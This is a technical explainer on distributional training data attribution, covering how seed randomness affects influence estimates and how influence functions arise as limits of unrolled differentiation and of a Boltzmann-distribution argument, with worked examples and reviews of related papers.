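# Distributional training data attribution and what influence functions predict

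## From one trained model to a distribution of trained models

Training data attribution (TDA) is the study of how a machine-learning model depends on its training examples. The standard question is how the trained model would differ if some of those examples had been missing. Retraining without them always gives an answer, but a data set may hold millions of examples and one training run may be expensive, so TDA methods are designed to predict the result without retraining. Researchers use the predictions to find faulty data, choose training data and explain why a model produced a particular output.

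A neural network's training starts from random weights (its adjustable numbers) and works through the data in small batches drawn in random order. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so runs on the same data with different seeds produce different networks. "The model without this example" therefore does not refer to a single model. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how removing data changes the distribution of trained models over seeds. It also shows that influence functions, a TDA method from 1970s robust statistics, already approximate this change.

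### Influence when training has one outcome

Suppose first that training is deterministic. Write D for a data set of N examples, θ\*(D) for the weights that training produces from it, and m for the measurement, a quantity read off the trained model such as its loss (its error score) on one test image. The classical influence of an example z is

Inf(z) = m(θ\*(D)) − m(θ\*(D∖z)),

where D∖z is the data set with z taken out. If m is a test loss and the influence is negative, removing z made the loss go up, so z was helping.

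Removing an example z from the data set is a discrete change, so the usual way to apply calculus is to reduce the example's weight continuously. Let L(θ) be the average loss over the N training examples and ℓ(θ) the loss on z alone, and consider the modified loss L − εℓ. At ε = 0, this is the ordinary training loss. Since z has weight 1/N in the average, setting ε = 1/N cancels its term exactly, which amounts to removing z.

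Now let θ(ε) be the minimum of the modified loss. The gradient vanishes at a minimum, so

∇L(θ(ε)) − ε∇ℓ(θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiate this with respect to ε and then set ε to zero. The terms still multiplied by ε drop out, leaving

H θ′(0) − ∇ℓ = 0, and hence θ′(0) = H⁻¹∇ℓ.

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how the loss curves around the minimum. The derivative θ′(0) is the response, the rate at which the final weights move as z loses weight, and the estimate H⁻¹∇ℓ is the influence function. Going the full distance to ε = 1/N in a straight line gives

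m(θ\*(D∖z)) ≈ m(θ\*(D)) + (1/N) ∇mᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ.

The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction that increases the loss on z, and removing z from training moves the weights that way. Multiplying by H⁻¹ makes this shift larger in directions where the training loss curves gently and smaller where it curves sharply.

The linear approximation can be accurate, as a one-parameter example shows. If we fit a single number θ to 100 data points with loss ½(θ − x)² on each, the minimum is at their mean, which we take to be 5. The Hessian is 1. For a point at x = 15, the gradient at the minimum is 5 − 15 = −10, so the formula predicts that removing the point changes θ by −0.100. The true change is −10/99, or about −0.101.

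This textbook argument assumes that L has one minimum and that training finds it. Strictly convex problems such as penalised logistic regression satisfy the first condition, but neural networks do not. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections gives different weights that compute the same function, so a good solution is almost never unique, and there are also many minima that compute different functions. Some directions in weight space may be flat, in which case H has zero eigenvalues and no inverse. Practitioners also often stop training before it reaches a minimum.

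The algebra doesn't require convexity, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out. Around any strict local minimum, the implicit function theorem guarantees a nearby minimum of L − εℓ for small enough ε, and the influence function describes how that minimum moves. This doesn't yet justify applying the formula to retraining, which starts again from random weights and may end at a different minimum.

### What random training does to the definition

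When training is random, θ\*(D) is a random variable, and the classical influence formula subtracts one random draw from another. Suppose the measurement follows a normal distribution across seeds with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1), and removing some example shifts it to N(0.3, 1). The difference between two independent runs, one with the example and one without, then has a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.41. About 42% of such pairs give the influence the wrong sign. With about 90 pairs of runs, the expected difference is two standard errors from zero.

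The randomness has several sources. *The FID Lottery* (2026) retrained an image generator while varying one source at a time. The initial weights, the data order and the noise that training adds at each step all changed the generator's FID, a standard score of image quality, and the noise had the largest effect. The paper also retrained the generator 24 times with all three fixed, which left only rounding differences from running on several processors, and concluded that these did not drive the spread in FID.

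Attribution scores have the same problem. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on part of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using two data orders that differed only by a swap of the first two images of one class. An image received a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later.

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured how large this noise is compared with the effect of a single example. They treat a trained network as a draw from a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over weights given the data, so the true influence of an example is also a random variable. They trained a two-layer convolutional network from ten random initialisations, kept five late checkpoints from each run, and repeated this with each training example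 left out in turn. To keep the computation manageable, they used 150 images from a three-digit version of MNIST and 500 from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For every pair of a training image and a test image, they used a t-test to check whether the average change in test loss was large relative to its spread.

The effect was usually not statistically significant. The average p-value was 0.331 on the digits and 0.692 on the photographs, above the customary threshold of 0.05. Holding the initial weights fixed and varying only the batches lowered these to 0.025 and 0.487, which suggests that initialisation adds more noise than batch order. The p-values were higher for a larger model, with a vision transformer on the same digits averaging 0.786 when batch order was the source of randomness. They were also higher with more data, at least at the largest size, where a sample of 1,000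 pairs on the full 60,000-image MNIST averaged 0.761. Pairs with a stable effect were rare for the convolutional networks, and Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attribution only for those pairs.

These p-values are only a rough guide. A well-calibrated test would average 0.5 if no example had any effect, so a figure of 0.692 can't be taken quite at face value. The test also treats all 2,500 pairings of 50 models trained with the example and 50 trained without it as independent observations, and the data sets are tiny. But the main finding, that seed noise is often much larger than the effect of one example, fits the arithmetic above and doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

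That finding concerns single examples, however. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports on the influence of whole domains of text in PolyPythia, a family of language models trained repeatedly with different seeds. Which domains mattered, and when, was broadly the same across three runs at 160 million parameters and three at 410 million, apart from one anomalous run at the larger size. In these language models, data order seemed to add somewhat more variation than initialisation did, the reverse of what was found in the small image networks. The influence of a large block of data can evidently be well above the seed noise, and the main source of that noise may differ between settings.

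### Making the distribution the target

The common remedy is to average over training runs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes researchers retraining five or more times on each reduced data set, and often running the attribution method several times as well, to approximate an expected output. Averaging makes influence well defined again, but it assumes that the mean is what attribution should predict. Distributional TDA (d-TDA) does not restrict the target to the mean. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) groups d-TDA with other recent work that separates the target of attribution from the method of estimating it, and describes d-TDA as making training randomness part of the target.

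Let μ(D) be the probability distribution of the trained weights over seeds, and m#μ(D) the resulting distribution of the measurement. The goal of d-TDA is to predict how these two distributions change when D changes. Mlodozeniec and colleagues then define the distributional influence of an example as

DistInf(z) = Δ(m#μ(D) ‖ m#μ(D∖z)),

where Δ is some function that compares two distributions. The definition leaves Δ open on purpose. Writing X for the measurement with all the data and Y for the measurement without z, they give these versions:

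- **Mean influence** is E(X) − E(Y), the classical quantity averaged over seeds.
- **Variance increase influence** is Var(Y) − Var(X), positive when removal makes the outcome less repeatable.
- **Wasserstein influence** is W₂(X, Y), the least root-mean-square distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

For a single-number measurement, W₂ can be computed by sorting equally many draws from each distribution, pairing them in order, and taking the root-mean-square gap between pairs. It is never smaller than the absolute mean shift, and it is zero only if the distributions coincide. Because W₂ has no sign, it does not distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones.

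W₂² between two normal distributions is the squared difference of their means plus the squared difference of their standard deviations. For example, suppose the measurement is distributed as N(0, 1) with all the data, N(0.3, 1) without example A, and N(0.1, 1.5²) without example B.

| Version of influence | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Variance increase | 0 | 1.25 |
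| Wasserstein | 0.30 | 0.51 |

A matters three times as much as B by the mean, but B ranks first by Wasserstein distance, since √(0.1² + 0.5²) = 0.51. Someone worried about extreme outcomes would prefer the second ranking. The measurement exceeds 2 in about 2% of training runs with all the data, 4% without A, and 10% without B.

No choice of Δ is right for every purpose, as Panda and colleagues argue with an example. Deleting one training example might raise accuracy by 0.1% for certain, while deleting another raises it by 1% with probability 0.1. The mean gains are equal, but someone who will retrain once and wants a sure improvement should delete the first, while someone who will retrain many times and keep the best model should delete the second.

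Panda and colleagues propose measuring influence by how easily a statistical test can tell models trained with the example from models trained without it. In general, the result is a curve giving the lowest achievable rate of missed detections for each rate of false alarms. Two such curves can cross, so they don't always give a single ranking of examples. Panda and colleagues recover one by arguing that training consists of very many small steps, and that the combined curve then approaches the one for telling N(0, 1) from N(μ, 1), so μ alone determines the curve. Example A fits this scheme exactly, with μ = 0.3, but Example B involves a change of width, which no shift of a fixed-width distribution can reproduce. The limit theorem concerns the combined evidence of all the training steps, so a single final measurement can still behave like B.

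Measuring any of these quantities directly for every example in a data set would take too many training runs. With 50 seeds for each of the 60,000 digits in MNIST, it would take three million. In practice, one can train some models on all the data, shift each by 1/N times its response, and treat the shifted models as approximate draws from μ(D∖z). The response can come from the influence function or from unrolled differentiation, which differentiates through every update of a training run.

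### Does the choice of comparison change the ranking?

In a small synthetic regression, the most influential training point depends on whether influence is measured by the shift in the mean prediction or by Wasserstein distance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues fitted networks to a handful of points on a line and looked at the predictions for one test input. Removing the point x30 shifted the mean prediction most. Removing x31 shifted the mean only modestly but made the fitted curves spread out across seeds, and x31 had the largest Wasserstein influence. This is the A-and-B example in an actual network. It proves that such cases exist but is little evidence of how common they are.

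In a second comparison, the same researchers drew 20 random subsets of a data set, each missing a tenth of the examples, and trained 50 networks on each. They ranked the subsets by different measures of how much the measurement's distribution had changed. Because they actually retrained the networks, errors in an attribution method could not affect the rankings. They did this for MNIST and for Concrete, a small data set on the strength of concrete mixes. The table shows how closely each alternative ranking agreed with the ranking by absolute mean influence. The footrule distance is the total number of places the subsets must move to turn one ranking into the other.

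| Ranking compared with mean influence | Data set | Overlap in top 10% | Footrule distance (maximum 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | Concrete | 47% | 27.4 |
| Wasserstein | MNIST | 54% | 32.2 |
| Variance | Concrete | 8% | 129.7 |
| Variance | MNIST | 11% | 106.3 |

The top 10% of 20 subsets is two subsets, so an overlap of about 50% means the two rankings typically share one of them. Two unrelated rankings would overlap by 10% and be 133 apart on average. Wasserstein and mean influence therefore rank the subsets similarly overall but often disagree about the top two. On Concrete, the variance ranking is about as far from the mean ranking as a randomly shuffled list would be.

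Some of that distance may be noise. A variance estimated from 50 roughly normal draws has a standard error of about 20%, and removing a random tenth of the data may well change the true variance by less. In that case the variance ranking would look random regardless of the true ranking. The experiment also ranks random groups of examples. Single examples could differ more in how they affect the spread, as x31 does, but their effects are much harder to measure.

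The largest demonstration uses a latent diffusion model, a kind of image generator, trained on a collection of artworks called ArtBench-10. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained the model with five seeds and measured its training loss on a generated picture, which stands in for the picture's probability under the model. They used influence functions to pick out the training images with the most and the least influence on several generated pictures, ranking them by Wasserstein influence, by mean influence, and by influence computed from the seed 0 model alone. The three methods selected different images, so the choice of Δ changes what a user of the method would see on a realistic model. The rankings are predictions that were not checked by retraining, so the experiment does not show which of them is better. Five seeds are also very few for estimating the shape of a distribution.

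### Rankings that differ without any seed noise

Randomness is only one reason why "the influence of z" is ambiguous. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that influence has a definite value only once one specifies the behaviour to explain, the intervention on the example and the training process that follows. Methods that differ in any of these estimate different quantities, and researchers often mistake the differences between their results for approximation error.

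To separate the two, they used penalised logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. That problem has a unique minimum, so the results cannot depend on which minimum training reaches. They compared rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Ranking examples by their effect on a test image's loss and by their effect on its logit (the model's raw score for the class) gave a τ of only 0.408, with both effects computed exactly. Removing an example and giving it extra weight produced nearly the same ranking when the extra weight was tiny (τ = 0.980), but τ fell to 0.771 when it was large. Taking one gradient step on the example and re-optimising the whole model, as represented by the inverse Hessian, gave almost unrelated rankings (τ = 0.043). A small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 gave similar values of τ for the logit and single-step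 comparisons, 0.501 and 0.058.

The choice of behaviour can affect how well an attribution method works in practice. When Li and colleagues used attribution to find mislabelled photographs, switching the behaviour from loss to logit raised the detection score of TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities over training, from 0.349 to 0.602 out of a maximum of 1. The same switch lowered the score of an influence-function method from 0.535 to 0.421.

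Their definition of influence takes an expectation over any randomness in training, which makes it a mean influence. A full specification therefore also has to state the choice of Δ, which interacts with the choice of behaviour. Li and colleagues prove that two behaviours give identical rankings if one is a strictly increasing function of the other, but their proof compares single trained models, and the result can fail for averages over seeds. For instance, removing one training example might always give a test loss of 1, while removing another gives a loss of 0 or 2.2 with equal chance. The second removal then does more harm by mean loss, 1.1 against 1.0. The probability that the model assigns to wrong answers is 1 − e^(−loss), which rises whenever the loss rises, but its mean is 0.63 after the first removal and 0.44 after the second, so the order reverses. Wasserstein distances also depend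 on the scale of the measurement, so one still has to choose between loss and probability, and state the choice, when comparing distributions instead of means.

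## How influence functions arise as the limit of unrolled differentiation

Unrolled differentiation finds the response r by applying the chain rule to every weight update in a training run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use it in their Algorithm 1 to shift each trained model by r/N. For a run with final weights θ, the predicted measurement without z is m(θ) + (1/N)∇mᵀr. They then use the chosen Δ to compare the shifted models' measurements with the original ones.

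Each shifted model comes from one of the originals, so the two sets are correlated. This makes mean influence easier to estimate, because the seed noise in the original measurements cancels and only the variation in the shifts remains. The shifts can change the spread of the measurement only if they differ from run to run.

### Following the response through training

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training method, draws a batch of B examples at each step and moves the weights against the batch's average gradient. The step size η sets how far they move. Differentiating this update with respect to the downweighting of z gives a second recursion alongside the one for the weights:

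θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜgₜ

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηₜHₜ)rₜ + ηₜ(N/B)δₜ∇ℓ(θₜ)

Here gₜ and Hₜ are the average gradient and Hessian over the batch, I is the identity matrix, and δₜ is 1 if the batch contains z and 0 otherwise. The response starts at zero because the initial weights do not depend on the data.

The term (I − ηₜHₜ)rₜ carries forward the existing displacement between the perturbed and original runs. In a direction with curvature σ, it multiplies the displacement by 1 − ησ. With small steps, the displacement therefore shrinks where the curvature is positive, stays the same where it is zero, and grows where it is negative. The last term adds a new displacement along ∇ℓ whenever z is in the batch.

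The N in the recursion's factor N/B comes from multiplying z's gradient by 1 − Nε in the update, so that ε = 1/N removes z, just as it does in the loss L − εℓ. A batch contains z with probability B/N, so the average push per step is η∇ℓ. Mlodozeniec and colleagues print the multiplier as 1 − ε, which removes z at ε = 1, but their text removes z at ε = 1/N and so divides the response by N. Taken together as printed, these would make the shift N times too small.

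If training draws every batch independently, the next pair (θ, r) depends only on the current pair and a fresh random draw, so the sequence is a Markov chain and standard results on long-run behaviour apply. Many training programs instead shuffle the data once per pass, which breaks this independence. The problem is more serious when a model's behaviour determines its later training data, as in reinforcement learning. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* proves that replaying the recorded data cannot, in general, recover an example's effect in that setting.

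Each update uses only the latest θ and r, so memory use does not grow with the length of the run, and computing time is proportional to the number of steps. Automatic differentiation computes the product Hₜrₜ without forming Hₜ. But each example or group to be removed needs its own response, which takes an amount of compute comparable to another training run, so this forward method saves little over retraining.

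Applying the chain rule backwards from the end of training covers all the examples at once. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, point out that this normally requires storing every intermediate set of weights. MAGIC, which computes the derivative exactly, also needs a separate backward pass through the whole training run for every prediction, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026). Influence functions need much less computation and storage because they use only the final weights.

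### The limit theorem

Once the weights converge to a minimum, the average Hessian and gradient in the recursion stop changing, and the response r converges to a solution of Hr = ∇ℓ. If H is invertible, the solution is H⁻¹∇ℓ, the influence function. Mlodozeniec and colleagues make this precise in their Theorem 2, which also covers minima with flat directions. That theorem builds on their Theorem 1, a standard result that SGD with suitably shrinking steps converges to points where the gradient of L is zero.

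Theorem 2 concerns runs whose weights converge to local minima, meaning points with zero gradient and no negative curvature. Under six assumptions, the pair (θ, r) converges with probability 1 to the set of pairs

(θ\*, H⁺∇ℓ + n),

where θ\* is a local minimum, H and ∇ℓ take their values there, and n is any vector in the null space of H. The pseudo-inverse H⁺ inverts H in the curved directions and gives zero in the flat ones. Runs that approach a saddle point fall outside the theorem, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues expect their responses to diverge.

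| Assumption | Requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The Hessian of L and the gradient ∇ℓ are bounded and Lipschitz continuous (their rate of change has a limit) | Makes the continuous-time version of training well defined |
| A2 | The step sizes have an infinite sum, but their squares have a finite one, as with ηₜ = 1/t | Lets training travel any distance while the batch noise dies out |
| A3 | θ and r stay bounded | Rules out runaway training runs |
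| A4 | At every minimum, ∇ℓ has no component in the null space of H | Prevents a steady push along flat directions |
| A5 | The nonzero eigenvalues of H at the minima stay above some positive number | Keeps H⁺∇ℓ bounded |
| A6 | Near the minima, continuous-time training converges uniformly, and its distance from the endpoint has a finite integral over time | Limits the total disturbance to r while the weights settle |

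None of these assumptions requires convexity. A1 to A3 are the usual conditions for SGD to converge, except that A3 also assumes a bounded response. A4 holds automatically for flat directions that come from a symmetry shared by L and ℓ, since moving along them changes neither loss. Mlodozeniec and colleagues regard A6 as the most substantial. It holds for a distance that shrinks like e^(−t) but not for one that shrinks like 1/t.

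The proof replaces SGD with gradient flow, its limit for infinitesimal steps:

θ̇ = −∇L(θ), ṙ = −H(θ)r + ∇ℓ(θ).

Let x be the gap between r and its proposed limit H⁺∇ℓ. As θ nears its endpoint, the part of x in the curved directions approximately follows ẋ = −Hx, so it decays at a rate of at least the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. The leftover terms vanish as the weights settle, and A6 keeps their total finite. Nothing pulls back the part of x in the flat directions, which is why the theorem leaves n unspecified. The proof then returns to SGD. Batch noise averages to zero at each step, and the steps shrink, so late in training SGD follows the flow ever more closely over any fixed stretch of time. (One lemma in the appendix gives the limit a minus sign, but setting ṙ to zero confirms the plus sign in the theorem.)

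For example, suppose a model has two weights and H = diag(2, 0), so the loss curves only along the first weight. If ∇ℓ = (1, 0), the flow gives r₁ = 0.5(1 − e^(−2t)), which reaches 0.43 at t = 1 and tends to 0.5, the value that the pseudo-inverse gives, while r₂ stays at zero. If ∇ℓ were (1, 0.1), which A4 rules out, r₂ would equal 0.1t and grow without limit.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues checked the theorem on the Concrete dataset, using a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, small enough that they could compute its exact Hessian. They used both unrolled differentiation and influence functions to predict how the network's output would change on 103 test points. The correlation between the two sets of predictions reached about 90% late in training. It was higher for smaller step sizes, which keep SGD closer to the flow. Removing the null-space part of the unrolled response, with eigenvalues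 below 10⁻⁴ times the largest counted as zero, hardly changed the predictions.

The training recipe included momentum (which mixes earlier gradients into each step), an initial warm-up of the step size and slight weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The agreement suggests that the limit is useful beyond plain SGD with shrinking steps. But correlation does not measure whether the shifts have the right size, and two methods can agree while both wrongly predict the results of retraining.

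### Training that stops early

Before Theorem 2, Bae and colleagues had already derived a formula resembling the influence function from unrolled differentiation. Their method, SOURCE, divides a run into segments and treats the Hessian and gradient as having fixed averages within each. For K steps of size η, it replaces the factor 1/σ in the inverse Hessian with

(1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ.

This is the expression from the two-weight example, with σ = 2 and t = ηK. It also explains damping, the common practice of adding a small number λ to every eigenvalue before inverting. Practitioners usually choose λ by trial, but Bae and colleagues show that λ = 1/(ηK) roughly reproduces the effect of a finite training run. The table compares the factors for 100 steps of size 0.1, so λ = 0.1.

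| Curvature σ | Pseudo-inverse | Unrolled for 100 steps | Damped inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In directions of low curvature, training ends long before the response reaches its limit, so the pseudo-inverse can overstate the response by a factor of ten. Damped influence functions are roughly equivalent to SOURCE with one segment. SOURCE estimates the average response over batch orders, whereas Theorem 2 applies to each run separately. Algorithm 1 needs the response of each run because the average shift is not enough to predict how the spread across runs changes.

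### From the response to retrained models

The theorem describes how one run changes when the weight on z decreases infinitesimally. Algorithm 1 uses that derivative to predict the effect of removing z completely. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* reports that the exact derivative predicts the effect of data changes on a test loss almost perfectly. But *MathaMAGICal* (2026), which uses MAGIC with the initial weights and data order fixed, finds that the validity of the attribution depends on the training recipe. Predicting the distribution over seeds raises a further difficulty, because removing z can change which minimum a run reaches.

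Suppose half of all runs end at a minimum where the measurement is 1 and half at another where it is 0, and removing z changes the split to 49:51. The mean then falls by 0.01. If the gradient of the measurement is zero at both minima, influence functions predict no change, because they account only for small shifts around each minimum and not for runs that switch between them. Making ε smaller does not make this error negligible, because the number of runs that switch and the size of the local shifts shrink in the same proportion.

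At any finite time, unrolled differentiation reflects switching between the minima through very large responses in the few runs that pass close to the ridge separating them. As training continues, those responses grow and the runs still near the ridge become rarer. Convergence with probability 1 describes the typical run and can leave out the contribution of these rare runs entirely, so Theorem 2 does not guarantee that the average response over seeds converges to the average influence function.

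Removing a data point can also have a large effect where the derivative is zero. Take two weights and two data points, with loss ½(θ₁ − 1)² on one point and ½(θ₂ − 1)² on the other, z. Training on both brings both weights to 1, where the gradient on z vanishes and the influence function is zero. Retraining without z leaves θ₂ at its starting value. If the starting values follow N(0, 1) across seeds, so does θ₂ after retraining, yet Algorithm 1 predicts that it is always 1. If z's loss is multiplied by any positive factor, however small, long enough training still brings θ₂ to 1, so the whole change occurs when that factor reaches zero. The example satisfies the theorem's assumptions on any bounded region of weights. It is extreme because z alone determines one weight, but any network that fits all its training data exactly under squared error has zero influence functions for every example,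 and retraining without an example could still change the network.

The theorem also doesn't cover many training recipes, such as SGD with a constant step size, which keeps fluctuating around a minimum, and the optimiser Adam, which rescales the gradient for each weight. If Adam's rescaling settles to a fixed invertible matrix P, the response r stops changing where P(∇ℓ − Hr) = 0. This again gives Hr = ∇ℓ, so a similar limit is plausible. The requirement that training converges may be less realistic than the requirements on the optimiser, since developers rarely train networks that far, as *Under the Influence* (2026) notes.

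### The proximal account

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that influence functions in neural networks approximate something other than retraining. They called it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Starting from trained weights θˢ, it gives the weights θ that minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) − εℓ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

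The Bregman divergence Dᵢ measures how far the prediction on training example i has moved. With the loss ½(prediction − target)², Dᵢ is half the squared change in the prediction. The middle term pushes up the loss on z, and the last term keeps the weights close to θˢ. At ε = 0 the minimum is θˢ, even if training stopped early, so the definition does not require convergence. Linearising the PBRF gives the damped influence function with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, a substitute for H that has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses.

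To test this, Bae and colleagues trained networks on a tenth of MNIST and removed 20 random examples, one at a time. They used influence functions to predict how each removal would change the test loss, and compared the predictions with the changes from three procedures: retraining from the original initial weights, continuing training from the trained weights without the example, and computing the PBRF. The table gives the rank correlation between the predictions and the results of each procedure.

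| Network | Retrained | Continued | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues attribute most of the mismatch to the procedures computing different things. Retraining starts from different weights, has no term keeping the weights near θˢ, and may train an unconverged model further. The errors from linearising the PBRF and approximating the inverse Hessian were smaller.

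Seed noise could also explain the results in the "Retrained" column. Each value there uses only one retraining run per example, so noise could hide an accurate prediction of the mean. With only 20 examples, unrelated rankings would also give correlations of about ±0.23 by chance. Noise in the initial weights cannot explain the weak results in the "Continued" column, because those runs start from the trained model. Additional training is a more likely cause there, and Theorem 2 excludes it by assuming that training runs to its limit.

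The two accounts are compatible. The PBRF describes a local change to one model, whether or not that model has converged, while d-TDA combines such changes over many seeds to approximate the retrained distribution. The PBRF needs weaker assumptions, but it does not by itself predict what retraining would produce. It is still a common justification for influence functions, and appears in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), *Steering by Influence* (2026) and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

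### Approximating the inverse Hessian

For a large network, the Hessian is too big to store, let alone invert. EK-FAC, the usual approximation, treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's eigenvectors from two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its exact Hessian has 10¹² entries, while EK-FAC needs only about three million numbers for the same layer.

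Following Theorem 2, Mlodozeniec and colleagues use a pseudo-inverse with EK-FAC in most of their experiments, discarding eigenvalues smaller than 10⁻⁴ times the largest in the same layer. Otherwise, rounding errors could turn a zero eigenvalue into a tiny one whose inverse would dominate the rest. EK-FAC can also get the overall scale of the predicted changes badly wrong, which moves every sample in Algorithm 1 too far or not far enough but doesn't affect rankings by mean influence. They correct the scale with a single multiplier, chosen so that applying the true Hessian and then the approximate inverse returns the training gradients nearly unchanged.

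Another approach solves for the product of the inverse Hessian and a vector v by repeating the update r ← r − α(G + λI)r + αv, where G is the Gauss–Newton Hessian, λ the damping and α the step size. Apart from the damping and the use of G, this is the response recursion with the weights frozen at their final values. Like that recursion, it progresses slowly in directions of low curvature, and it can take thousands of iterations. ASTRA, introduced in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), speeds it up by using EK-FAC to rescale each step, and usually converged in under 200 iterations.

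ASTRA's more accurate inverse improved predictions of the results of retraining. Wang and colleagues measured this with the linear datamodelling score (LDS), the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing random subsets of the training data. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, averaging predictions over several trained models gave an LDS of 0.25 with EK-FAC and 0.6 with ASTRA.

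Wang and colleagues also found that directions of low curvature matter, because restricting influence functions to the more sharply curved directions substantially lowered the LDS on MNIST and FashionMNIST. This is consistent with the Concrete result, which concerned directions that are flat or nearly so, but it makes the threshold in the pseudo-inverse an important choice. A threshold that is harmless in a small regression network could discard useful directions in a larger one, whereas damping keeps them at reduced strength.

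## A second derivation from the Boltzmann distribution

Theorem 2 follows individual training runs to their end. In their other derivation, Mlodozeniec and colleagues start from a formula for the whole distribution of final weights, the Boltzmann distribution:

p_ε(θ) = e^(−β(L(θ) − εℓ(θ))) / Z.

As before, ε is the amount by which training downweights z, and Z is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the distribution favours low loss. If one point has a loss 0.01 higher than another, its density is 37% of the other's at β = 100 and about 0.005% at β = 1,000. As β grows, almost all the probability gathers at the global minima.

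This distribution arises from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to each SGD update:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜgₜ + √(2ηₜ/β) ξₜ,

where each ξₜ is a fresh draw of standard normal noise. With suitably shrinking steps and enough time, the weights settle into the Boltzmann distribution wherever they started. Ordinary SGD has no added noise, but its random batches have a similar effect, so the Boltzmann distribution is a plausible model of where it ends up.

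The resemblance is loose because batch noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and real training runs rarely last long enough for the initial weights to stop affecting the result. Initialisation was the larger source of noise in the small image networks of Nguyen and colleagues, yet it has no effect on a Boltzmann distribution.

### The best small shift

Suppose we have models drawn from P₀, the distribution with z at full weight, and want models drawn from P_ε. Theorem 3 considers moving each model from θ to θ + εr(θ), where r is bounded and smooth and the move is invertible for small ε. It compares the result with P_ε by the KL divergence, the average log ratio of two densities, which is zero only if the distributions coincide. The criterion is

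F(r, ε) = lim (1/β) KL(shifted P₀ ‖ P_ε) as β → ∞.

Let r be an allowed shift that equals the influence function H⁺∇ℓ at every global minimum, and let r′ be any allowed shift that does not. By the theorem, F(r, ε) ≤ F(r′, ε) when ε is small enough.

A model with one weight shows why. Let L = ½aθ² and ℓ = gθ. Then P₀ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(βa), and downweighting z moves the mean to εg/a without changing the variance. Shifting every draw by εr moves the mean to εr instead. For two normal distributions with equal variance, the KL divergence is the squared difference of their means divided by twice the variance, so

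KL/β = ½aε²(r − g/a)².

This is zero at r = g/a, which is the gradient divided by the curvature, the influence function.

For a general loss, the KL divergence also has terms for the entropy of P₀ and for the way the shift stretches space. These grow more slowly than β, so they vanish in the limit. What remains is the average of L − εℓ over the shifted models, minus the lowest value that L − εℓ takes anywhere. F is therefore an excess loss. Since ∇L = 0 at a minimum, the leading part that depends on r is

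ε²(½rᵀHr − ∇ℓᵀr),

which is smallest when Hr = ∇ℓ.

The theorem as printed is slightly too strong when H has flat directions. Adding a component along them to r leaves this expression unchanged, so terms of order ε³ determine which shift has the lower divergence, and that shift is not necessarily the one the influence function predicts. As in Theorem 2, the component of the shift along the flat directions remains undetermined.

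Theorem 3 has five assumptions of its own, none of which requires convexity:

- **A1:** the first three derivatives of each example's loss are bounded.
- **A2:** the nonzero eigenvalues of H at the global minima stay above some positive number.
- **A3:** the loss on z is the same at every global minimum.
- **A4:** the perturbed distribution has a finite total, so that Z exists. (The printed condition concerns the loss itself, but the definition needs it for the exponential.)
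- **A5:** the loss attains its minimum.

Taken literally, A1 excludes the quadratic example above because its slope grows without limit, but the conclusion still holds there. A3 is the most restrictive in practice.

### Differences that vanish in the limit

Dividing by β removes any difference between the distributions whose KL divergence stays bounded as β grows. If removing some data halves the curvature at a minimum without moving the minimum, the standard deviation of the weights rises by 41%. But the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is about 0.10 at every β, so this change contributes nothing to F. The theorem therefore determines r only at the minima. It does not determine how the spread around a minimum changes, which matters for variance influence.

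The same limit can hide a change in which minimum a run reaches. Suppose L has two equally deep and equally wide global minima, so that P₀ gives each a probability of 0.5, and suppose the loss on z is higher by d at the first minimum. Removing z multiplies the odds of the first minimum by e^(βεd). If βεd = 1, the split goes from 50:50 to about 73:27. Small shifts miss this change, as with the switching runs described earlier, and leave the split at 50:50. If the measurement is 1 at the first minimum and 0 at the second, its true mean rises from 0.50 to 0.73. The KL divergence between the two splits is 0.12, and dividing it by β = 50,000 gives 0.0000024.

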